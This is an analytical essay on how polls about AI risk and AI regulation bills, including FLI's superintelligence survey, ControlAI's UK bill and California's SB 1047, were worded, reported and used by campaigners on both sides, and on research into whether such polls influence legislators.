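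Common Dreams, a progressive news site, used the headline "Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity". Public First had asked people to estimate the risk, and none of the answer options mentioned fear. A person can consider a risk moderate without fearing it, as many people do with earthquakes. The article's first sentence was more accurate because it described a "certain" to "moderate" risk, though the strongest answer option was "almost certain".

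Other outlets went further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), on the technology site Futurism, reported that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of destruction. "Chance" refers only to probability, but people often use "risk" to mean severity as well, so the two words may get different answers. Interia summarised the 63% as people who see a serious threat. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's article *Politico* had a headline saying that 63% believe in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse, although only the 17% had said anything close to that.

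Landymore also concluded that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", because only 26% thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. According to The Express Tribune, about half thought the leaders believed their own warnings. But people can think the leaders are sincere and still think they are wrong, as many do with their political opponents.

Opponents of AI regulation used the same figure. A conservative commentator's Townhall article, *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), cited the 63% as proof of a moral panic among the public and called it "quite a sea change" since December 2025, when another pollster had found Americans about equally split between supporting data centres, opposing them and having no clear view. Opinions on data centres nine months earlier can't show whether fear of extinction has risen. In this case a campaigner and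 an opponent both benefit from making the public sound as frightened as possible, since fear can be presented as either a demand for action or a panic.

Keeping the qualification takes very little space. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported that 63% saw at least a "moderate risk", gave the two stronger answers separately, and warned against assuming that the majority is right. Apart from rounding 63% up to two thirds, the other outlets also reported the numbers correctly, but they changed the wording around them. This most misrepresented the 26% in the middle, who were presented to readers as "terrified".

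### The AI Policy Institute's two purposes

AIPI says it aims both to gauge public opinion and to shape it, and it presses lawmakers to act on its findings. These aims can conflict, because gauging opinion well means asking questions whose answers could embarrass the sponsor, and a sponsor who hopes to shape opinion would prefer not to publish such answers.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) report on its June survey, fairly presents the case against regulation in its introduction, including faster drug discovery, cheaper legal and medical advice, and competition with China. But it concludes that "the same majority" prefers binding oversight across all of the survey's framings, which a list of percentages can't establish. If 55% of voters support one proposal and 71% support another, as few as 26% may support both (55 + 71 − 100). The real overlap is surely much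 larger, because people who like one safety rule tend to like others, but to measure it AIPI would have to count the voters who chose oversight every time. Politicians have reason to care about the overlap, since a stable bloc of voters is worth more at an election than majorities whose members change from question to question.

AIPI also highlights that only 16% of respondents support overriding state AI laws, the least popular proposal it tested. This figure is useful to a group lobbying Congress because it concerns a specific decision members could make.

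### The Future of Life Institute's survey and statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. FLI published its national survey at the same time. Public opinion would help decide when the ban ends, but the statement does not specify which survey question would measure buy-in or what percentage would be enough.

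The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all intellectual tasks, which mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. They then rated six reasons to develop such AI and six reasons not to. The full results show that reasons on both sides were rated about equally. Solving all major scientific challenges was considered a good reason to go ahead by 67% of respondents, while 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to, and 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control. An organisation that wanted superintelligence could have used the 67% figure in its headline.

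FLI also asked how, if at all, companies should develop superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives separate figures for the two most cautious answers, and the figures for most of the other answers can be calculated from FLI's totals.

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| It should never be developed | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
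| Answers that FLI classed as "ambiguous" | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Not in any of these groups | about 4% |

FLI most often used the figure 64%, the sum of the first two rows. Its press release for the October launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), described these people as wanting no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, although nearly half of them had said never. The sum is still a fair measure of support for the statement's first condition, because both groups oppose building such systems now. Transformer reported the two answers separately. It also disclosed that FLI donates to its publisher, so a reader who judged sources only by their conflicts of interest would have skipped one of the more informative accounts.

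Max Tegmark, FLI's president, used a much higher figure in the same press release, saying that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone as an opponent of the race except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. The 31 points between 64% and 95% are the 11% who were content with normal business processes, the 16% whose answers FLI itself called ambiguous, and the people who gave no clear answer.

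The 5% figure also depends on the question. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents it as the share who support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Elsewhere in the survey, where people could support several approaches, 39% of those who knew least about AI supported unrestricted development. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone made up nearly 6% of all respondents. Supporters of unrestricted development are evidently a minority, but they make up more than 5% of respondents.

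Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said that nobody building these systems had been asking humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did", but FLI had surveyed only 2,000 Americans. The Fortune article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) included a picture caption stating that the public "generally agreed with the statement", though respondents had answered the survey more than two weeks before FLI launched the statement.

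The Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter that the signatures and the poll together create "a powerful consensus opinion", which answers critics who used to dismiss worries about superintelligence for lack of scientific and public support. The poll represents a wider public than the signatories, who chose themselves, and the signatories include people who know the subject well, while most respondents know little about AI. But this doesn't show that the two groups agree on a policy. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter followed the statement with a poll in which nearly 70% of voters thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important, but many people who want oversight would presumably not sign a call for a ban.

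In February 2026, FLI announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation, expanding its advertising and lobbying. Later that month, Tegmark urged lawmakers to turn "overwhelmingly popular red lines" for AI into law.

### ControlAI and the British bill

Campaigners in Britain have worked closely with members of Parliament. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for help in preparing for it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reproduces parliamentary records. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked the non-profit group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Outside groups of every kind help politicians with speeches.

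MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI published its own draft bill on September 7, 2026, and that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons the next day. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It would also have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems and seek an international ban.

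On September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published the letter. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

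Without government support, such a bill has little chance of becoming law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that backbenchers often introduce bills to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers, and predicts that this one will not get much further than its second reading, scheduled for November 13. Like a commissioned poll, the bill gives journalists something to report and ministers something to respond to.

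Lists of supporters can mislead in the same way as percentages. Sobel wrote that he had joined a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The two Houses have roughly 1,400 members, so the coalition includes about one in eleven of them, and the letter's signatories were about one in twenty. The others may be opposed, undecided or too busy to reply. The signatories selected themselves, as respondents to an open poll do, though a politician who signs in public risks more than someone who answers a survey.

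ControlAI has also cited polls in its British campaign, but Sobel's bill defines superintelligence differently from the way FLI described superhuman AI in its survey. As quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Intelligence is not part of this definition. FLI defined superhuman AI for its respondents by how well it performs intellectual tasks, and its examples included scientific discoveries and the coordination of global shipping. Someone could easily want to allow the AI that FLI described but ban the AI defined in the bill.

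To test support for the bill itself, a pollster would have to use its definition and ask whether people want to ban AI that can overpower the authorities and endanger the country, and hardly anyone would say no. A question about AI "smarter than humans" would be less leading but would describe a different law. The best solution is probably to tell people what the bill would require of companies, such as which kinds of research they would have to give up or report, and then ask for an opinion.

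Some of ControlAI's opponents have exaggerated its role in legislation. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) quotes a claim that the American bill on superintelligence "was drafted in London" and that ControlAI had admitted this to Time magazine. But Time reported, in the passage RedState reproduces, that ControlAI wrote the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. RedState had better support for naming a funder, the investor Jaan Tallinn, who led an early funding round for Anthropic. Readers should know who funds campaigns as well as polls.

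### A poll for the Sanders and Casar bill

The American bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced it in early September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

About a week later the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most respondents had probably answered before they heard of him.

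Common Dreams paraphrases the question as asking about a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. The paraphrase leaves out details that could affect the result, such as whether respondents knew that Sanders was behind the bill, whether they heard any arguments, and how the pollster explained "superintelligent". The 63% support among Republicans would be much more remarkable if the question named Sanders.

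Even in paraphrase, the question is double-barrelled. A voter might want a pause until there are rules but oppose a permanent ban, or want to ban superintelligence but leave today's companies alone. A single yes-or-no question is still a reasonable way to ask about a bill, because members of Congress will also have to vote on the whole package. The 68% is therefore better evidence of opinion on the whole bill than on either part.

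Far fewer people chose to stop or ban AI development in the Quinnipiac and AIPI polls, which also offered a slowdown or guardrails. Many of the 68% would presumably choose something milder if a pollster offered it. Sanders and Casar can fairly claim that a majority of likely voters would accept their bill, but not that it is most voters' first choice.

In the days after the poll, Sanders relied mainly on warnings from the people who build AI rather than on its results. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that these developers admit the technology could threaten humanity's future. At a campaign event in Washington on September 15, where Bannon also spoke, Sanders complained that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution". A poll can support that complaint, but insiders' warnings are a stronger argument that the danger is real, since poll respondents have no special knowledge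 of it.

### Message testing and its critics

Blue Rose Research's 2026 report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, tests messages for Democrats. ITIF, which favours innovation and is wary of regulation, called it propaganda and "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". ITIF cut parts of the questions it quotes, but it includes enough for readers to judge most of its objections.

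In the main question on workers, respondents had to choose between helping American workers, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Although both options mention a downside, they are not balanced, because the first limits companies' profits while the second eliminates ordinary people's jobs. A voter who wants to help workers and also give companies incentives has no option to choose. A Democratic candidate could use the finding that the first message beats the second, but the result doesn't show how many people oppose incentives for technology companies.

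ITIF also objects to a statement that the economy is "already rigged for the elite", who use new technology to "further stack the deck". Sixty-four percent of respondents agreed. The wording is loaded and the format encourages agreement, so the 64% is not a neutral measure. But ITIF overstates the problem when it says that Blue Rose treated the statement as an established fact, because respondents were free to disagree with it. The statement may have influenced answers to later questions, depending on where it appeared in the questionnaire, which ITIF doesn't report.

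ITIF's complaint about the headline is weaker. Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to a near tie on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. ITIF dismisses the first result as science fiction and says the second "reflects actual public sentiment". But both questions are about the future, and both answers are real opinions. A person can be hopeful about AI in general and still expect superintelligence to do harm. Blue Rose should have given both figures equal prominence, but ITIF would have led with the near tie instead.

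ITIF's most serious charge concerns an advert Blue Rose showed respondents, which claimed that AI is "projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says the figure has no credible basis and that mainstream economic estimates are nowhere near it. If so, the test has a practical flaw as well as an ethical one. It measured the advert's effect with the 75% figure included, so a campaign that substituted a defensible number would not know whether the advert still worked.

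ITIF's objection to the phrase "cost-of-living crisis" is weak. It points out that median wages had risen modestly over the past year, but people can struggle with rent and groceries even when the median wage is rising. ITIF is also promoting its own position. It argues that the poll should have asked about governments' "frankly poor job" of helping displaced workers find new employment, an issue on which it has already published an agenda. A question containing that phrase would be as leading as the ones ITIF criticises.

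Message testing is legitimate. Companies, charities and parties all do it, and a campaign that believes in its cause has good reason to. The harm comes from presenting the results as public opinion. A group can avoid this by asking the neutral questions first, publishing the full questionnaire in order, and labelling any answers that came after an argument or an advert.

### The case for campaign polling

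Campaigners have a good reason to pay for polls. A small group with a lot at stake can organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and benefit every American adult by $10. The public would gain more than $2.6 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, but every company would hire a lobbyist and no individual would do so over $10. Unless someone measures what the unorganised majority thinks, lawmakers will hear mostly from the companies.

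The companies have other ways to be heard. In the January debate, Lord Hunt mentioned that Meta was putting $1 million into a scheme to bring AI experts into the British government. Common Dreams reports that the AI industry has spent tens of millions of dollars on lobbying and political campaigns in the United States. By comparison, a poll of a thousand people is a cheap way for campaigners on the other side to get a hearing.

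Some opponents reply that the public may be wrong. Townhall accepts that majority opinion matters, but quotes the 18th-century statesman Edmund Burke, who held that a representative owes voters his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. This is a sound objection to citing a poll as evidence that AI is dangerous, but it has less force against Sanders's and Aguirre's complaints about the lack of public input. They argue that people who would bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. People don't need to estimate the risk correctly to have that say, just as patients can refuse an operation without being able to calculate the odds.

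The argument for measuring opinion holds only if the measurement is honest, and an unorganised majority can't correct the group that claims to speak for it. The 11% who told FLI they were content with normal business processes had no spokesman to object when Tegmark counted them among the 95%. FLI itself has called for more such surveys by independent researchers. When a bill threatens someone's business, opponents may also pay for their own poll, as they did over SB 1047 in California.

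## Rival polls on California's AI safety bill, SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both polled voters on the bill and announced opposite results. The bill, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous abilities, adopt safeguards and be able to shut them down. The harms it covered were the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous AI that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

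The bill's supporters polled first and most often. In May the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). AIPI published the first of its own polls, the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), in July and ran two more in August. AIPI wasn't a co-sponsor, but it wanted regulation, and it had partnered on *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* with Encode Justice, a youth group that later co-sponsored SB 1047. A third co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, paid for questions in YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

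On the other side, the California Chamber of Commerce hired the firm Bold Decision, whose *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that voters opposed the bill. In September, AIPI ran a joint poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Three universities with no stake in the bill also asked about it in USC's *State poll* (2024). The figure for AIPI's late-August poll comes from The American Prospect, a progressive magazine.

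| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What the question told people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters, from the voter file | An unnamed proposal for safety tests, with examples of catastrophes and no opposing case | 77% support |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians, web panels | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
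| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters, online | The bill as it then stood, with both sides' arguments on its main provisions | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters, online | A new agency, fines on startups and companies leaving, with no supporting case | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |
| AIPI | Late August | Californians | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 70% support |
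| Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Nearly the same description as in May, with no opposing case | 78% support, 12% oppose |
| USC and two state universities | September 12–25 | 1,685 likely California voters | Safety measures for developers of advanced AI | 57% support, 15% oppose |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters, web panels | An agreed description, with arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |

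### The words that made the difference

AIPI's second poll and the Chamber's are the most useful to compare because both surveyed about 1,000 Californians online within nine days. Supporters led by 40 points in AIPI's poll and trailed by 18 in the Chamber's, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Bold Decision told respondents that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and expose "small startup companies" to fines that could reach tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California. The question didn't mention safety tests, any danger from AI or the $100 million threshold. Fortune (2024) reported that this threshold and a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) would exempt most smaller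 startups.

Just before this, Bold Decision had told respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the AI industry. California had about 18 million jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have increased employment by more than half. Respondents then learned of a law that might drive the industry away.

The warning about companies leaving can't by itself explain the Chamber's result, because AIPI's July respondents had read a similar one. They were told that opponents expected needless red tape, companies moving out of state and particular harm to small developers, and they still supported the bill by 59% to 20%. The polls differed mainly in how they described the bill. AIPI presented the harm to small developers as a claim by opponents, whereas Bold Decision presented the fines on startups as a fact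 about the law. AIPI also said what the bill was for. In YouGov's 2023 experiment on a pause, adding an argument hardly changed the result, but those respondents all read about the same pause, while the Chamber's respondents were in effect judging a different bill from AIPI's.

AIPI's wording was also slanted, though less so. It mentioned "catastrophic harm" and biological weapons, and presented opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which few opponents would choose as their best argument. The May poll was more one-sided, because it described "reasonable safeguards" against AI that could shut down the power grid and gave no reason to object. After respondents heard more about the main provisions, support rose from 77% to 82%.

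The polls also covered different versions of the bill. SB 1047 would have created a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, until Wiener amended the bill on August 15 to remove it, so the Chamber had some basis for mentioning a new agency. When AIPI described the division in July as overseeing "developer compliance with AI safety requirements", 53% supported it, 13% opposed it and 34% weren't sure. In early August, ten days before the amendment, 56% of AIPI's respondents wanted to keep the division in the bill.

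Support for SB 1047 was 59%, 65% and 70% in AIPI's three polls. Between the first two, opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, so the supporters' lead grew by only one point. More people had taken a side, perhaps because of the news coverage or because AIPI asked the question differently.

None of these results measures fear of losing control of AI. AIPI's summary of the supporters' case mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, which most readers would take to mean misuse. The provision closest to loss of control was the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down in an emergency. In July, 73% supported it and 6% opposed it, one of the largest margins of support for any part of the bill. Neither this question nor AIPI's later one about an "off switch" mentioned any drawbacks.

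### The joint poll by AIPI and Dean Ball

After critics objected to its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Ball in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle on a method before they see the results. The first question described the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt), followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two percent of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

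Respondents then read more of the opponents' arguments, including that AI laws should deal with current harms and that the national government should handle long-term risks. When asked which side they agreed with more, 54% chose the supporters and 28% chose the opponents.

Then AIPI and Ball named people and groups on each side. The supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Elon Musk, a large trade union, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The opponents included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, and many startups and investors. This time 48% sided with the supporters, 33% sided with the opponents, and 19% weren't sure.

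The supporters' lead therefore shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between samples can't explain the drop. But the change of question could explain part of it, since a voter may support a bill while thinking that its opponents have the better arguments. Only a split-sample experiment could show how much the arguments and names contributed.

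The results by party suggest that the names mattered. Between the second and third questions, the share siding with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats, who had just learned that Pelosi opposed the bill. Among Republicans, who had just learned that Musk supported it, the share went from 46% to 47%. If voters do follow familiar politicians in this way, opinion on SB 1047 could have shifted considerably in a real election campaign.

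### What an agreed questionnaire can and can't fix

Agreeing on the wording prevents each side from inventing a weak case for the other. The joint poll replaced "fear mongering" with an argument about open-source AI that a thoughtful opponent might make. Both sides also find it harder to dismiss a result after approving the question. The joint poll is also a useful check on AIPI's earlier work. AIPI found a lead of 39 points in July with its own wording, and then one of 37 points with Ball's help, so any slant in AIPI's wording probably didn't produce the majority.

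The question the two agreed on still left out the bill's $100 million threshold, which the Chamber's question had also obscured. It was almost 150 words long but referred only to "large AI models." Ball also spoke only for himself, so neither the Chamber nor the companies that opposed the bill had agreed to the wording.

AIPI's sample has the usual weaknesses of opt-in web panels, which agreeing on the wording doesn't fix. AIPI weighted it by education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election result, but doesn't list age as a weight. It also interviewed people only in English, whereas David Binder Research had used English and Spanish. A different team, using its own sample, found a 42-point lead in the universities' poll, which is some reassurance.

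Most voters probably knew very little about the bill. Neither AIPI in July nor Bold Decision in the questions it published asked whether people had heard of it. (Bold Decision did find that 87% had heard a lot or some about AI, which is another matter.) AIPI's July answers suggest that much of the support was soft:

- 59% supported the bill after reading about it, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. Another 15% wanted a vote against, and 38% weren't sure.
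- Asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option, 60% chose "just right". At least a third of the sample must have judged how strict the bill was without knowing whether it should pass.
- 47% said that their representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. It would make 38% more likely to vote for that person and 16% more likely to vote against.

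A balanced summary tells respondents what each side thinks is important, but they have only a minute to consider it. One alternative is a deliberative poll, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving an opinion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country, 52 from Colorado, and control groups. The results show what people might think after studying the law, which can be quite different from what voters think now.

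### How each side publicised its numbers

The Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter shortly before the final votes in the legislature. The American Prospect reports that the Chamber did not publish the full results until later that day. Rosenblatt wrote in his summary that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation, jobs and the economy. Respondents had read that claim in the wording of a question, but none of the five questions in his memo asked whether they were concerned about it.

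Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said that it described "a made-up bill". A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill called the question badly biased and was surprised that only 46% of respondents opposed the bill. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, replied that the wording came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. The bill did contain penalties, but "state bureaucrats" is not statutory language, and few startups would have spent enough to be covered. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists several points that opponents had misrepresented, including the range of developers covered.

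In a push poll in the strict sense, campaign callers pretend to conduct a survey so they can spread negative claims to as many voters as possible, and they have no use for the answers. The accusation is wrong in that sense, because Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and the Chamber wanted the answers. But the question was so leading that the 46% is almost no evidence of what Californians thought of the actual bill.

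Supporters also overstated their results, though their questions were better. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, the press release for the July poll, claimed a "decisive public mandate". It said support was "even higher" among Democrats (71%) and independents (51%), although 51% is lower than the overall 59%, and it left out the 44% support among Republicans. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) called the same 59% "broad and overwhelming support".

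The claim that tech workers were especially supportive of the bill was weaker still. AIPI found 64% support among them and 58% among everyone else. The detailed results from AIPI (2024) don't give the number of tech workers, but comparing their answers with those of the whole sample suggests roughly 80 to 150. The margin of error for a group that size is at least 8 points, even before weighting, so the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. Tech workers were also less supportive than others (60% against 68%) and more opposed (23% against 9%) when asked about the bill's central requirement, that companies test large models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm. Yet *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stated without qualification that tech workers were more likely than the general public to support the bill.

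Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) based its headline on a question about whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. Twenty percent said he should reject it. On the previous question, which did have that option, only 12% opposed the bill and 10% weren't sure, so most of the undecided may have chosen rejection when they had to pick. The release also cited the May poll as showing that 77% of Californians favoured "the bill", although that poll's question was about an unnamed proposal.

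AIPI's headline for the joint poll, that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, came from the first question. On the third question, only about 1.5 times as many sided with the bill's supporters as with its opponents. AIPI published the results of all three questions in its release. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, also contrasted the opponents' "biased poll" with the result of 62% to 25%.

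### The veto and later polls

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

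The universities released their poll the next day, too late for either side to use it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the veto exposed "a dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action", as quoted in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. CalChamber (2024) listed the veto among the year's major policy wins. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) describes as an attempt to make AI developers disclose their safety protocols. Newsom signed it that September.

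Other opponents may have written a poll together since 2024, but it has not become normal practice. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, commissioned a survey of 866 likely voters in the district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California. The group announced that most respondents opposed his "efforts to weaken" protections against catastrophic AI risk. Two months later, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported 75% support for a Massachusetts bill that would require major AI developers to create safety frameworks. Anthropic, one of the companies that had pressed for changes to SB 1047, sponsored that poll.

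## Whether survey results influence lawmakers and the public

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although every poll except the Chamber's had found more supporters than opponents. Two years later, the British government rejected ControlAI's bill on superintelligence. Campaign groups still pay for polls because they assume lawmakers are more likely to act on a view if they see that a majority holds it. Political scientists have tested that assumption on other subjects, with mixed results.

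### Showing lawmakers what their constituents think

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals, including a one-off tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted, and the random selection makes it hard to explain the difference by anything other than the survey results.

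The state House has 70 districts, so the sample averages about 150 people per district, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points in each. Some legislators seem to have learned something even from these rough figures.

Alexander Coppock's corrected reanalysis of the data, *Information Spillovers* (2016), did not find enough evidence that the information also influenced legislators who didn't receive it. His 2014 analysis had concluded that it had influenced them through colleagues with similar politics, which nearly doubled the estimated total effect. But because of a coding error, that analysis had treated all the legislators as equally close in ideology. The correction doesn't change the original result for legislators who got the letters.

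Politicians have something to learn from surveys about their constituents' opinions. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014 and compared their beliefs about their constituents with estimates of real opinion on nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by more than 20 points on gun control. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed that constituents opposed it by three to one. Politicians had a good idea of which districts were more conservative than others, but they placed nearly all of them too far to the right.

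Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians overestimate how conservative voters are partly because of who contacts them. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House. Contact from American Republicans can't be the whole explanation, because Pilet et al. (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, found the same bias in most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Another possible cause is that people assume others agree with them. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes research by Alexander Furnas in which government officials, lobbyists and media figures all thought public opinion was closer to their own views than it was.

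Broockman and Skovron's nine issues did not include AI, which divides the parties less than guns or marriage do, so the study's results don't predict which way politicians misjudge public opinion on AI. If Furnas is right, aides' estimates of the public's worry about AI will lean toward their own views, so an aide who is excited about AI will underestimate that worry.

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried to correct legislators' misperceptions of their constituents' opinions. They invited 2,346 state legislators to visit a website with survey estimates of opinion on subjects such as abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. After three rounds of emails and one of phone calls, only 11% had looked at the estimates. In a second experiment, 2.3% looked. Legislators who saw the estimates were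 no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards.

Legislators' low interest in the survey results is well established, but their failure to learn from them is less certain. In the first experiment, some legislators saw opinion figures for their own district and others saw only figures for their region. An academic with no visible link to the website later asked them to estimate opinion in their districts. Their estimates were off by an average of 17.5 points if they had seen district figures, 15.8 points if they had seen regional figures, and 17.9 points on issues for which they had seen neither. Only about 57 legislators answered, 22% of those who had logged in, so the experiment could have missed a reduction in error of up to a third.

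The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the legislators were in different situations. In New Mexico, they received a few figures about a rebate shortly before voting on it. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to log in to read about issues on which most had probably taken positions years earlier. AI bills are more like the rebate, because voters don't follow them closely and many legislators haven't decided how to vote. A campaign poll should therefore have the most influence if it covers one legislator's district and arrives shortly before a vote. The Tech Oversight Project's survey of Jay Obernolte's district comes closer to this than AIPI's national figure of 84%.

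Legislators can dismiss a poll from a campaign group that wants a particular result, a problem Butler and Nickerson did not have. The New Mexico legislators moved towards their constituents' views, whatever those were, so a group that sent every member accurate district figures might also lose votes where its proposal was unpopular.

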